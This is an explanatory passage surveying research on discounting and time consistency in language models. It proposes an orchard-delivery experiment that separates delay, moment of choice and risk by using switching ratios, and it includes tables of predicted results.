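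A discount curve fitted to a model's answers means little unless the model chooses the later payment more often as it gets larger and less often as the delay gets longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern over a grid of amounts and delays. This result casts doubt on using any discount function to describe those models, but it isn't a test of consistency over time.

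In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test and found hyperbolic discount rates k below 0.005 in language models, compared with about 0.013 in people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for this test, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. *LLM economicus?* found the opposite, but it used different models and questions, so the two studies don't establish a trend. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient.

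Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models take deadlines into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Only frontier models such as Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached 95–100% correct. Because the test measures means-end reasoning, a model can pass it and still reverse its choice as a payment draws nearer.

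Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, come closer to testing behaviour over time. Their agents could claim a reward at any of 20 steps or keep waiting, and the study covers 84,540 runs with eight families of models. But an agent that claims the reward at step 12 may have planned to do so from the start, so an experimenter has to compare the claim with the agent's earlier plan to detect inconsistency.

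Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, altered the internal activity of language models along a direction associated with attitudes to risk. Making a model more risk-seeking also made it more patient, so the models may treat a delayed payment partly as an uncertain one, even if the prompt doesn't mention risk.

Results can also depend on how researchers ask the question. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position could change its score. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, which often chose one gamble but put a higher value on the other. An experimenter who asked for choices at one time and prices at another could mistake this disagreement for time inconsistency.

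### A test that separates delay, moment and risk

A direct test of consistency has an agent manage a simulated orchard over 70 days for an owner who wants fruit but hasn't said how soon. The agent chooses between an earlier delivery of 100 crates and a larger one ten days later. The experimenter varies the size of the later delivery to find the *switching ratio*, the ratio of later to earlier crates at which the agent picks the two deliveries equally often.

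The agent faces these choices on day 0 and again on day 30, with the earlier delivery due either immediately or 30 days later. The table shows what four kinds of agent would do if delivery were guaranteed and they valued fruit in proportion to the number of crates.

| Agent | Day 0: deliveries on days 0 and 10 | Day 0: days 30 and 40 | Day 30: days 30 and 40 | Day 30: days 60 and 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
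| Exponential, γ = 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Sliding hyperbola, k = 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Dated hyperbola, k = 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Exponential, but γ falls to 0.96 by day 30 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three columns correspond to the near, far and revisited answers that Halevy compared, so comparing the second and third columns tests time consistency. A tester who asks only on day 0 can't distinguish the two hyperbolic agents.

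The experimenter then repeats all four choices under three statements about risk:

- *Guaranteed*: every delivery will arrive.
- *Known risk*: each day there is a 2% chance that the orchard closes and all later deliveries are lost.
- *Unknown risk*: the daily chance of closure is constant, but chance set it before day 0, with an average of 5% and low values more likely than high ones.

A patient, risk-neutral agent would have switching ratios of 1 under the guarantee and 1.22 under the known risk. Under the unknown risk, its ratios on day 0 would be about 1.5 for the earlier pair of days and 1.2 for days 30 and 40. If it learned from the orchard's survival, the ratio for days 30 and 40 would still be about 1.2 on day 30. If it restored its original beliefs, that ratio would rise to 1.5.

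Comparing switching ratios is better than comparing how often the agent waits, because even a consistent exponential agent may choose its favourite more reliably as the rewards get closer. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options, vary the wording, check that the agent knows the date, and use the same question format throughout. Repeating the test with ten times as many crates would help detect a fixed habit of answering "now", because such a habit should matter less when more is at stake.

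Between day 0 and day 30, the agent must not learn anything else relevant to the choice. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that changes of choice are weaker evidence of inconsistency than researchers have often assumed. Suppose the earlier delivery is worth 1, and the later one will be worth 10 if a buyer turns up, which has a 20% chance, and nothing otherwise. A consistent agent plans to take the later delivery, which is worth 2 on average. If it learns whether the buyer will turn up before it has to choose, it will switch to the earlier delivery four times out of five.

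Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can identify inconsistency if they can put prices on the options. In this example, the agent would initially pay 1 to get the later delivery instead of the earlier one. After the news, it would pay 9 in one case out of five and −1 in the others, which still averages 1. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can often avoid the problem by controlling everything the agent reads and running many copies from the same saved state.

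Two additions to the test would help show how the agent deals with its later choices. The first lets some copies give up a few crates on day 0 to lock in their choice for day 30. The second lets some copies, but not others, see on day 30 what they answered earlier.

| Result | Hypothesis it excludes |
|---|---|
| Under the guarantee, the ratio for days 30 and 40 changes between day 0 and day 30 | The agent's discounting is time-consistent |
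| Under the guarantee, the ratio for the same delays changes between day 0 and day 30 | The agent's discounting is sliding |
| Under the guarantee, all four ratios are equal and above 1 | The agent discounts hyperbolically over these delays |
| Ratios are above 1 under the guarantee, and the agent believes the guarantee | Risk of closure is its only reason to discount |
| Ratios are 1 under the guarantee but higher under the known risk | The agent is impatient even without risk |
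| Ratios are the same under the guarantee and the known risk | The agent weights rewards by their stated chance of arriving |
| The ratio for days 30 and 40 changes under the unknown risk but not under the guarantee | Sliding time preference alone explains the change |
| The agent pays to fix its later choice | The agent is naive, or expects to keep its plan anyway |
| The agent keeps its plan only if it can read its earlier answer | Fixed weights on calendar dates explain its consistency |
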